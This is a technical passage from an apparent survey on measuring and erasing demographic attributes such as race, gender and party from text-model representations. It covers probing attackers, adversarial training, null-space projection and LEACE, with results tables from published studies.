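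Even a small amount of information can be very useful to an attacker. If there are two equally large parties, and a vector consists of one binary digit that lets an attacker guess the author's party correctly 60 percent of the time, the vector carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the party.

### Sampling error

An attacker's measured accuracy is an estimate. If its true accuracy is 50 percent and the auditor tests it on n independent texts, the standard error is √(0.25/n). For 1,000 texts this is 1.6 points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 3 points either way. The interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 1 point either way takes about 9,600 texts. With 1,000 texts, an auditor therefore cannot distinguish an attacker that does no better than guessing from one that is right 52 percent of the time.

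Texts by the same author resemble each other, which makes the real margin of error wider. Suppose that the 1,000 texts are 20 tweets each by 50 senators, and that the attacker's successes on two tweets by one senator have a correlation of 0.2. The tweets then give about as much precision as 208 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 7 points. When He and colleagues computed their intervals, they accounted for this kind of correlation by resampling whole people or patients, not single images. They also estimated how far above 0.5 their attackers would score from noise alone. Within groups that shared a task label, the estimate was 0.023 for the faces and 0.078 for the X-rays, where some combinations of diagnosis and chest tube were rare.

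### Why success and failure differ

One successful attack is enough to prove leakage, even if many others fail. Suppose an attacker reaches a balanced accuracy of 60 percent on 1,000 independent test texts, half from each group. Allowing for sampling error, its true balanced accuracy is very likely at least 57 percent. The best possible attacker does at least as well, so by the formula linking its balanced accuracy to total variation distance, the distance between the two groups is at least 0.14.

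If the attacker reaches only 50 percent, the interval of 47 to 53 percent applies to that attacker alone. The best possible attacker could still be right every time. The one tested may have had too little training data or been unable to represent the pattern, as with the linear attackers on the faces. Features that defeat one kind of neural network may also fail against another. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues found that features trained to resist one family of networks usually leaked more to other families.

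If several different attackers fail, each with plenty of data, the representation is less likely to contain a signal that an ordinary user would find by accident. A learning curve also helps, because an attacker whose accuracy is still rising when the data run out would probably do better with more. But none of this gives an upper bound on how well an untested attacker could do.

### The limits of estimating mutual information

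Mutual information covers every attacker, so estimating it directly might seem to avoid the problem. Several popular estimators train a neural network to push a lower bound on the mutual information as high as possible. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that all such bounds have a ceiling. Suppose a procedure computes a number B from N samples, and that, for every possible distribution, B is no larger than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99 percent. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with a probability of at least 96 percent,

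B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

The ceiling is 18.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) for 1,000 samples and only 32.6 nats for a million, even if the true value is in the hundreds.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable (the average information in its values), so it is enough to show that nobody can guarantee a high entropy from a sample. The proof starts with a variable that has a huge number of rare values, then builds a second version that replaces them with a smaller set of equally likely values, some multiple of N² in number. A sample of N from either version will probably contain no repeats among these values, so the two samples look alike. The entropy of the second version is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. Since B must be valid for both versions and is calculated from samples that look alike, it must stay below that figure for both.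 McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE, one of the neural estimators, gives accurate results from a manageable number of samples.

The ceiling hardly affects measurements of party or gender. An attribute with two values carries at most 0.69 nats, and with 1,000 samples an attribute would need about 150 million equally likely values before the ceiling mattered. Even so, a small estimate does not prove that the information is small, because the estimate is only a lower bound and the true value could be higher.

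Better estimators cannot fix this without further assumptions. Suppose there are so many possible vectors that none occurs twice in the sample. In one world, each author's party is a coin flip unrelated to the vector. In the other, a single coin flip for each possible vector sets the party of every author whose text produces that vector. Samples from the two worlds look the same, but the mutual information between vector and party is 0 in the first and 1 bit in the second. An upper bound on leakage that holds against all attackers therefore requires an assumption, such as a limit on the number of possible vectors.

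### Probes that find the task instead of the attribute

A successful attack proves that the attribute is predictable, but it may not show why. In the earlier example of a bill that only one party supports, the attacker can predict party from the author's stance alone. This is leakage, but the result can mislead someone who wants to know whether other traces of party remain, or who uses the probe to decide what to delete.

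Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied this problem with four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location |
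| Artificial sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

The experiments used several versions of each dataset, in which the task label matched the attribute in a fraction κ of the examples. At κ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always match. The experiments also included "clean" classifiers, trained only on examples with one value of the attribute, such as tweets by women, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it.

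When κ was 0.5, a probe for the attribute was right about 50 percent of the time on vectors from clean classifiers for MultiNLI and the artificial sentences. Its accuracy rose with κ, although the vectors came from the same kind of clean classifier. Kumar, Tan and Sharma conclude that the probe was using the task feature and that its success falsely suggested the attribute was present. The evidence that the attribute was gone is a failed attack by a simple probe, so faint or nonlinear traces could have survived, but they would not explain why accuracy rose with κ.

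One might expect a probe to ignore the task when the attribute's own features are good enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that it may not. Their proof concerns classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and logistic regression approaches such a boundary after long training on separable data. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first determined by the attribute and the second by the task:

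| | Vectors | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | (1, 1) and (3, −1) | 2 and 2 |
| Group B | (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) | −2 and −2 |

The probe can identify the group from the first number alone, which leaves the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If it uses the sum instead, it gives the task as much weight as the attribute, and the distance increases to 1.41.

Null-space projection, a popular way to remove attributes, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this many times. In the example, the first round turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which destroys their task information. The other two vectors become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which still reveal the group.

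The method should not change a clean classifier. In the experiments, however, it eventually reduced the classifier for MultiNLI to random guessing for every κ above 0.5, and those for the two Twitter datasets to below 60 percent accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also examined the artificial sentences with κ = 0.8 at the point where task accuracy first dropped, which is a usual signal to stop. By then, the method had already made a clean classifier use the attribute, and changing only the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

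In these experiments, the task classifier stayed fixed while its input vectors changed, which is a harsh condition. When Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier after every step, the damage was milder but still considerable. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when κ was above 0.8, and at the usual stopping point for κ = 0.8, changing sentence length still shifted the prediction by about 10 points.

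Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to defeat a probe. They measured how much worse a classifier does than a clean one on examples that break the usual link between task and attribute. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced this gap without closing it, and on the Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. When they started adversarial training from a clean classifier, the gap grew. The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling near κ, as expected if only the task feature remained. But they prove that an encoder that keeps the attribute can give the same probe accuracy as one that removes it, so this accuracy does not show whether the attribute was removed.

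These results also undermine amnesic probing, which removes an attribute by null-space projection and treats a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model used the attribute. The clean classifiers lost accuracy too, even though they did not use the attribute.

The theorems assume that task and attribute occupy separate numbers in a fixed representation. This is rarely true of real encoders, but the experiments did not depend on it. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every removal method based on probes will fail in similar ways, but they tested only two. LEACE uses means and covariances to compute what to remove and trains no probe, so the proof does not apply to it directly. It can still have the same underlying problem, because when task and attribute are correlated, the group means usually differ along the task direction too.

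An auditor can reduce the confusion by balancing the data so that the task label does not help predict the attribute, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with occupation and gender. To test a removal method without relying on theory, Kumar and colleagues propose applying it to a classifier that does not use the attribute, and rejecting the method if the classifier uses the attribute afterwards.

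## Experiments with adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers train a classifier to predict the protected attribute while the encoder is still learning, and they train the encoder to make that classifier fail. An auditor instead attacks the encoder after training, when it is fixed. On text, adversarial training usually reduces leakage, but new classifiers trained on the fixed encoder's output have mostly still recovered part of the attribute.

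### Gradient reversal

The system has three parts. The encoder h turns a text x into a vector h(x), a task classifier c predicts the task label y from the vector, and an adversary adv predicts the attribute a from the same vector. Let L be the loss, which grows as predictions get worse. Training adjusts the adversary to minimise

L(adv(h(x)), a)

and adjusts the encoder and task classifier to minimise

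L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), a)

The weight λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts against doing the task well.

Most developers implement this with gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky proposed in 2015 for adapting image classifiers to new kinds of images. An extra layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the vector on unchanged, but multiplies the training signal by −λ on its way back to the encoder. The same step that improves the adversary therefore changes the encoder in the way that most worsens the adversary's predictions.

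Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression with weights w, and p is the probability it gives to group 1. The signal that reaches the encoder is then

−λ (p − a) w

For a text from group 1, this pushes the vector along −w, towards the side where the adversary predicts group 0. The push is always parallel to w, so training removes only what this adversary currently uses. If w shrinks to zero, the adversary gives every text the same probability and the push stops, whatever else the vector contains.

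An adversary can also score 50 percent because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose the vector is a single number, +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the adversary has learned that positive means A. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong every time until it relearns the rule, and then the encoder can swap them again. The adversary averages about 50 percent over training, yet an attacker trained on any frozen copy of the encoder would always be right. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem. One of its losses penalised the probability the adversary gave to the correct group. With only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and a separate probe could still recover the attribute.

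Even if the adversary's accuracy stays at 50 percent, the representation may still encode the attribute. Kumar and colleagues prove that training can favour an encoder that keeps the attribute if doing so widens the margin between the task classes while the adversary stays at chance. The training is also unstable, and *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls it "hard to get right and often touchy".

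### Elazar and Goldberg's test on tweets

Some early work on private text representations reported only the adversary's accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked what a separate attacker could find. They used two collections of tweets. In one, the race labels come from a statistical model of each user's words and location, so they are proxies that closely follow dialect. The other contains tweets by 436 users, with gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over) inferred mainly from their LinkedIn profiles.

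The encoder had to predict either a tweet's sentiment, after the researchers had removed the emojis that defined it, or whether the tweet mentioned another user, after they had removed the mentions. They balanced the data so that guessing scored 50 percent and the task label gave no hint of the attribute. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and that transformers have since largely replaced. Once it was trained, Elazar and Goldberg froze it and trained an attacker with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. All figures are percentages:

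| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 and 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 and 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 and 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 and 72.5 |

The adversary's accuracy ended within 4 points of 50 percent in every case, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that little or no leakage remained. If leakage is measured as accuracy above 50 percent, adversarial training removed 59 percent of the race leakage on the sentiment task but only 16 percent of the gender leakage.

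These conditions were hard for the attacker because the encoder had learned to hide race in the same tweets the attacker trained on. The attacker for race on the sentiment task reached 59.7 percent accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training. By the formula for the best attacker, the total variation distance between the two groups' vectors was therefore at least about 0.19, apart from sampling error. Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder had only memorised how to remove the protected attribute from its training tweets. If it had, attackers trained and tested only on those tweets should have scored 50 percent, but they scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent.

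The leakage was uneven across tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random starting points, trained an attacker on each encoder, and selected the tweets on which at least nine attackers agreed. The attackers were right about 776 of these 946 tweets, or 82 percent. An outsider with vectors from only one encoder could not combine predictions this way, but the result shows that an average accuracy of 56 percent can hide some authors who are much more exposed than others. These tweets contained rarer words than tweets that split the attackers evenly. Training seldom updates the vectors of rare words, so these vectors may have kept their association with one group.

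The emoji encoder DeepMoji, which was trained on 1.2 billion tweets but not trained to hide anything, leaked far more. Attackers recovered race from its vectors with 84.7 percent accuracy, gender with 67.2 percent and age with 67.1 percent. Elazar and Goldberg's networks, trained only to predict these attributes from the tweets, reached 83.9, 67.7 and 64.8 percent.

Some of the attackers' success may not carry over to other people. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, returned to the mention task in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. Attackers did poorly on new samples, even from the same source, whether or not the encoder had been trained with an adversary. The researchers conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one sample. This is plausible for gender and age, because Elazar and Goldberg do not report keeping each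 of the 436 users' tweets on one side of the train-test split. The objection is weaker for race on the sentiment task, where the tweets come from a pool of 2.8 million users and the attacker did better on unseen tweets.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

If a weak adversary is the problem, a stronger one might solve it. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ between 0.5 and 5, and trained up to five adversaries at once from different random starting points. The attacker stayed the same size. Its accuracy was:

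| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| One, standard | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| One, best larger size | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| One, best other weight | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

With about 10,000 test tweets, each figure has a margin of error of about 1 point, and choosing the best of several settings makes the third and fourth rows look slightly better than they are. Even so, no setting reached 50 percent, and none was best in every case. The lowest figure for age required a λ of 5, which reduced accuracy on the mention task to 69.0 percent. With the same λ, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

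Increasing the adversary's capacity sometimes made it less effective. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlated in the training data, a standard adversary reduced race leakage from 73.5 to 60.6 percent, but larger adversaries reduced it only to between 63.8 and 69.4 percent. Using five adversaries worked best, reducing leakage to 58.6 percent.

*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) also found that, for vectors of 512 to 2,048 numbers, five adversaries left less of the unwanted signal to recover than one did. The signal came from a flaw in datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another, which is that a model can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone.

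### Diverse adversaries and scrubbing

Several adversaries may all end up using the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a penalty that grows when the adversaries' internal vectors overlap, which pushes each one to find the attribute in a different way. They placed two trainable layers on top of a fixed DeepMoji and used the race-labelled tweets. In the training data, 80 percent of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80 percent of those in Standard American English were sad, while the test data were balanced. A linear attacker then tried to recover race, once from the last hidden vector and once from the sentiment classifier's output. The averages over ten runs, in percent, were:

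| Method | Task accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Attacker on the vector | Attacker on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 84.5 | 61.1 |
| Null-space projection | 68.5 | 25.1 | 66.6 | 66.2 |

Decisions became much more equal, but the vectors leaked almost as much dialect information as before. The sentiment classifier uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and adversarial training evidently changed that sum far more than the rest of the vector. This is an improvement for someone who receives only the decisions, but anyone who receives the vectors can still tell the two dialects apart 84 percent of the time. Han and colleagues partly attribute this leakage to the fixed encoder. That can't be the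 whole explanation, because the two trainable layers above DeepMoji could have discarded the information.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained the whole encoder, which consisted of BERT, a 2018 transformer, and a small network called a scrubber that processed its output. They mainly trained both to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible, rather than reversing the gradient. On the race-labelled tweets, the F1 score of a newly trained nonlinear probe fell from 81.7 to 58.2, where guessing scores 50. For gender it fell from 68.6 to 48.6 and for age from 59.0 to 50.5, with almost no loss on the task. These results are better than Elazar and Goldberg's for gender and age, but not for race. BERT started with more race information than the LSTM, and although the scrubber removed more, the probe still scored 8.2 points above chance, compared with 4.8 for the LSTM with five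 adversaries.

The success was also limited. On a smaller set of tweets labeled for both age and gender, an adversary against gender alone left the gender score at 64.2, and only adversaries against both attributes brought the two scores down to about 54. The scores near 50 apply only to the scrubber's output. BERT's own vector, one step earlier, still gave 69.7 for race and 62.3 for gender.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their scrubbing method converges without leaking the attribute if the adversary predicts it as well as any classifier could. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments show that this condition easily fails, and the adversary in the scrubbing experiments was only a single-layer network.

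### Ideology without the news outlet

In political text analysis, researchers have used adversarial training to keep ideology and remove other information. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) classified news articles as left, centre or right. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets through AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of individual articles. Only 3 percent of the articles had a different label from their outlet, so a classifier could do well by recognising the outlet's style. BERT was right about 80 percent of the time when it was trained on other articles from the same outlets. On 12 outlets it had not seen, its accuracy was 36.8 percent, lower than the 41.7 percent from always choosing the most common label.

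Baly and colleagues then added an adversary trained to predict the outlet, using gradient reversal with a λ of 0.7. Accuracy on the unseen outlets rose to 46.2 percent. Another method reached 51.4 percent by training the encoder to place articles with the same leaning from different outlets closer together than articles with different leanings from the same outlet. Baly and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

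The gain on unseen outlets suggests that the classifier relied less on outlet style, but it does not show how much outlet information the vectors still held. Baly and colleagues trained a separate BERT model to name the outlet, and it was right 80.1 percent of the time, but they report no such attack on the encoder trained against the adversary. Nearly all of an outlet's articles share one leaning, so a vector that reveals the leaning also narrows down the outlet. Removing all outlet information would therefore leave the vectors hardly better than a constant guess at predicting the leaning in this collection.

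### Less leakage and fairer decisions

Many researchers remove protected attributes in the hope of fairer decisions. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested this link with eight training methods, on the race-labelled tweets and on the biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues. Their fairness score is 100 minus a typical gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' true positive rates. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a nonlinear attacker. Five of the methods show the pattern:

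| Method | Fairness, tweets | Leakage, tweets | Fairness, biographies | Leakage, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Diverse adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Adjusted sampling of the training data | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Attribute given to the model | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive training that mixes the groups | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |

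A model that received each person's race or gender as an input was about as fair as the one trained with adversaries. Contrastive training leaked the least information about these attributes, but on the biographies its decisions were slightly less fair than those from ordinary training. Across methods, the correlation between fairness of representation and fairness of decisions was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies.

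Shen and colleagues conclude that there is little or no linear relationship between leakage and fairness. The correlations are weak evidence because they rest on five runs each of a few methods, one of which leaks by design. But the examples in the table are enough to show that leakage can fall without decisions becoming fairer, and vice versa.

This is consistent with the bound on the demographic parity gap, which limits decisions only when leakage is close to zero. An attacker accuracy of 78.8 percent on balanced data means a total variation distance of at least 0.58, so some classifier using those vectors could still have a parity gap of 58 percentage points.

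Independence also does not guarantee equal true positive rates. The earlier example of a digit that is 1 for qualified men and unqualified women shows this even when task labels and groups are balanced, although Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that independence does guarantee equal rates in that case. To make true positive rates more equal, *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) gives the adversary the task label as an input. On two datasets, this achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness than standard adversarial training.

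The gains in task accuracy on the tweets probably also depend on using skewed training data and unskewed test data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, compared adversarial with ordinary training on medical images. When test data resembled training data, adversarial training left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups, in all eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

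### Near chance on one vector of a large model

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also compares the adversary used in training with an attacker trained afterwards, this time on models that estimate age. Increasing the adversarial weight mostly lowered leakage, but the attacker, a logistic regression, still recovered a considerable amount of the protected information.

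A test on a large language model came closer to complete removal. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to summarise hospital stays and tried to hide the patient's recorded race. They applied gradient reversal to the vector of the prompt's last token and updated only a small set of added weights. The test set held 2,500 records split equally among five racial groups, so guessing would score 20 percent, and no patient appeared in both training and test data. Recovery of race from the last-token vector fell to near chance, and the summaries stayed useful.

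Liu and colleagues applied gradient reversal only to the last token's vector, and race remained much easier to recover from the average of all the prompt's token vectors than from that vector. Leakage did not fall steadily during training, so the final version of the model was not necessarily the best. They therefore chose among saved versions by attacking each one on validation data.

For the last-token vector, this supports only the weakest of the five claims of absence, which is that particular attackers do little better than guessing. A developer who uses adversarial training can report how much leakage fell for a named vector and named attackers, but cannot conclude from this that the attribute is gone.

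## Linear erasure and what its proof covers

Adversarial training changes the encoder and gives no guarantee against a new attacker. Linear erasure applies one fixed linear map to the encoder's output vectors without changing the encoder. The map is simple enough that researchers can prove which predictors can't recover the erased attribute, at least on the data used to compute the map.

### From one gender direction to null-space projection

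The approach began with word embeddings, which give each word a single vector whatever the context. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They computed a gender direction g, of length 1, from ten such word pairs, and subtracted from every neutral word its component along g:

x′ = x − (x · g) g

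They also adjusted pairs of gendered words so that each neutral word was equally close to both members. By their measure, neutral words then had no gender bias.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this measure misses much of the bias. It took the corrected vectors of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and sorted them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9 percent of another 4,000. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Subtracting one direction hardly changes the distances between most words, so words with the same bias stay close together.

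Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead. Each round of their method, null-space projection, trains a linear classifier with weights w and then replaces each vector x with

x − (w · x) w / ‖w‖²

Each round trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it learned, so that classifier gives every vector the same score. The rounds continue until no new classifier beats guessing. On gender-biased words, removing ten learned directions lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", left it at 80.7 percent. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent.

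The method deletes many directions, which can remove information needed for the task. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT's vectors of the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. Kumar and colleagues found similar damage. The decision to stop also rests only on the latest classifier's failure to recover the protected attribute.

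### Why equal means are enough

Two methods from 2022 needed far fewer directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* deleted only the line through the two groups' mean vectors. This single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection and disturbed the other words less. R-LACE resembles adversarial training, but with a fixed encoder. It trains a linear predictor of the attribute while adjusting a projection, which deletes a fixed number of directions, to make the predictor fail. R-LACE searches for this projection by gradient steps, so it may not remove the attribute completely.

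*LEACE*, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, explains why a single projection can work. A linear predictor here is any function b + Wx of the vector x. The loss can be any function that is convex in the prediction, such as log loss or squared error. The following three statements are then equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- Every group has the same mean vector.
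- Every number in the vector has zero covariance with membership of every group.

Suppose first that all groups have the same mean vector. By Jensen's inequality, when the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss over a group is at least the loss at its average prediction for that group. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is its prediction for the group's mean vector. This prediction is the same for every group, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.

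For the converse, start from the best constant guess and ask whether a small weight on the vector would help. As in the earlier calculation for logistic regression, the slope of the log loss is proportional to the difference between the means. If the means differ, some small weight lowers the loss, so the constant was not optimal. The link to covariance is one line of algebra. If aⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else, then

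Cov(xᵢ, aⱼ) = P(aⱼ = 1) · (E[xᵢ | group j] − E[xᵢ])

which is zero exactly when group j has the overall mean in coordinate i.

The theorem therefore covers any linear predictor trained with a convex loss on the population where the group means are equal. It does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. *LEACE* also proves that every linear predictor has the same average output in each group, and calls this statistical parity. This is weaker than demographic parity for decisions, because equal average scores do not guarantee that the same share of each group scores above a cutoff.

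### The LEACE formula

A map of the form Px + b equalises the means exactly when P turns every column of Σ_xa into zero, where Σ_xa is the matrix of covariances between vector and attribute. Many maps do this, including the useless one that sends every vector to the same point. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_xa.

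Whitening rotates and rescales the centred vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The projection picks out the part of each whitened vector that correlates with the attribute. With two groups, this part lies along the line through their whitened means. Unwhitening converts that part back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from x. Computing the map requires labelled examples, but applying it to a new text does not.

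An example in the appendix of *LEACE* shows what whitening does. The first number in each vector is +1 or −1 at random. The second is the first plus the attribute, which is also +1 or −1 at random.

| Attribute | Original vectors | Second number deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) and (−1, −2) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |

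The group means differ only in the second number, so an orthogonal projection sets that number to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to restore the harmless part of the second, which reduces the mean squared change to 1. Both maps happen to remove the attribute completely here, because the two groups end up with identical vectors.

### Gender in BERT's vectors

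The main fairness test in *LEACE* used the final-layer vectors that a frozen BERT produced for the biographies. After erasure, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than guessing. R-LACE came close to this result with a similarly small change to the vectors, but took about a hundred times as long. Null-space projection did not reduce prediction to the level of guessing with a small change.

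| | Before LEACE | After LEACE | After LEACE, occupation classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on occupation | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Typical gap in true positive rates | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. In the last column, however, refitting the occupation classifier on the erased vectors restored about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed, and a recipient of the vectors would normally train a new classifier. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover true positive rates. The gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates within one occupation, whereas LEACE equalises the means over all occupations together.

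### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

Suppose each vector consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if a speech is about a bill to raise taxes and −1 if it is about a bill to cut them. The second is 1 if the speaker supports the bill and −1 if the speaker opposes it. Members of party A support tax rises and oppose tax cuts, members of party B do the reverse, and all four kinds of speech are equally common:

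| Party | Vectors | Mean | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The two parties' mean vectors are already equal, so the covariance with party is zero, Q is zero, and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. Any linear probe trained with log loss will assign each party a probability of one half, whatever the vector. Yet the product of the vector's two numbers identifies the party every time, so the total variation distance between the parties' distributions is 1, even though the proof of linear guardedness still holds.

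Real encoders probably also store a speaker's general attitude to taxes more directly, and LEACE would remove that part. But party information that depends on a combination of features can survive. In experiments by He and colleagues, small neural networks recovered face attributes after linear erasure.

Linear erasure can fail within subgroups. In the same four-point example, the second number alone gives the party among speeches about tax rises, so a linear probe trained only on those speeches is always right. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender might be hidden in the biographies as a whole but readable among nurses, so they trained each classifier in their procedure on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. A version of LEACE by He and colleagues uses a similar idea, equalising means separately within each task class.

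### What a chain of linear models can read

Recipients often pass vectors to one classifier and then act on its output. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell ask whether one log-linear model can learn the attribute from another's decisions. A log-linear model computes linear scores and turns them into probabilities, as logistic regression does for two classes and the softmax function does for more.

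If the task and the attribute both have two values, the proof shows that the task model's decisions reveal no more about the attribute than a log-linear attacker could read from the vectors. It assumes that each model outputs only two possible probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Two such models in a row are then equivalent to one model of the same kind, and guardedness already limits how much that model can recover about the attribute.

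Equal means are not enough for this result. A straight line can separate (1, 1) from the other three points, and an attacker who guesses party A only on that side of the line is right for 75 percent of the speeches. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell therefore also define a version of guardedness based on accuracy. If the two groups are the same size and no linear classifier can predict group membership with accuracy more than ε above 50 percent, then any yes-or-no linear classifier's rates of favourable decisions for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. For example, if no linear attacker exceeds 52 percent accuracy, the rates differ by at most 4 percentage points.

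With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. The argument uses the same four-point layout and a softmax classifier with one class for each point. For some positive number α, the four classes have these weights:

| Class | Weights | Score for the vector (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α(1, 1) | 2α |
| 2 | α(−1, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | α(−1, −1) | −2α |
| 4 | α(1, −1) | 0 |

The probability of class 1 for this vector is e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + 2 + e^(−2α)). It is 99.5 percent for α = 3 and approaches 100 percent as α grows. By symmetry, the classifier assigns each of the other points to its own class. A second log-linear model, which receives only the predicted class, assigns party A to classes 1 and 3 and party B to classes 2 and 4 without error.

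Each of the four scores is a linear function of the vector, so each has the same average for both parties. The party can be recovered once the softmax picks the largest score, because that step is not linear. In the tax example, the four classes would be ordinary stance labels such as "opposes a tax cut", and someone who sees only the labels can name the speaker's party. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell generalise the argument to any case where linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group.

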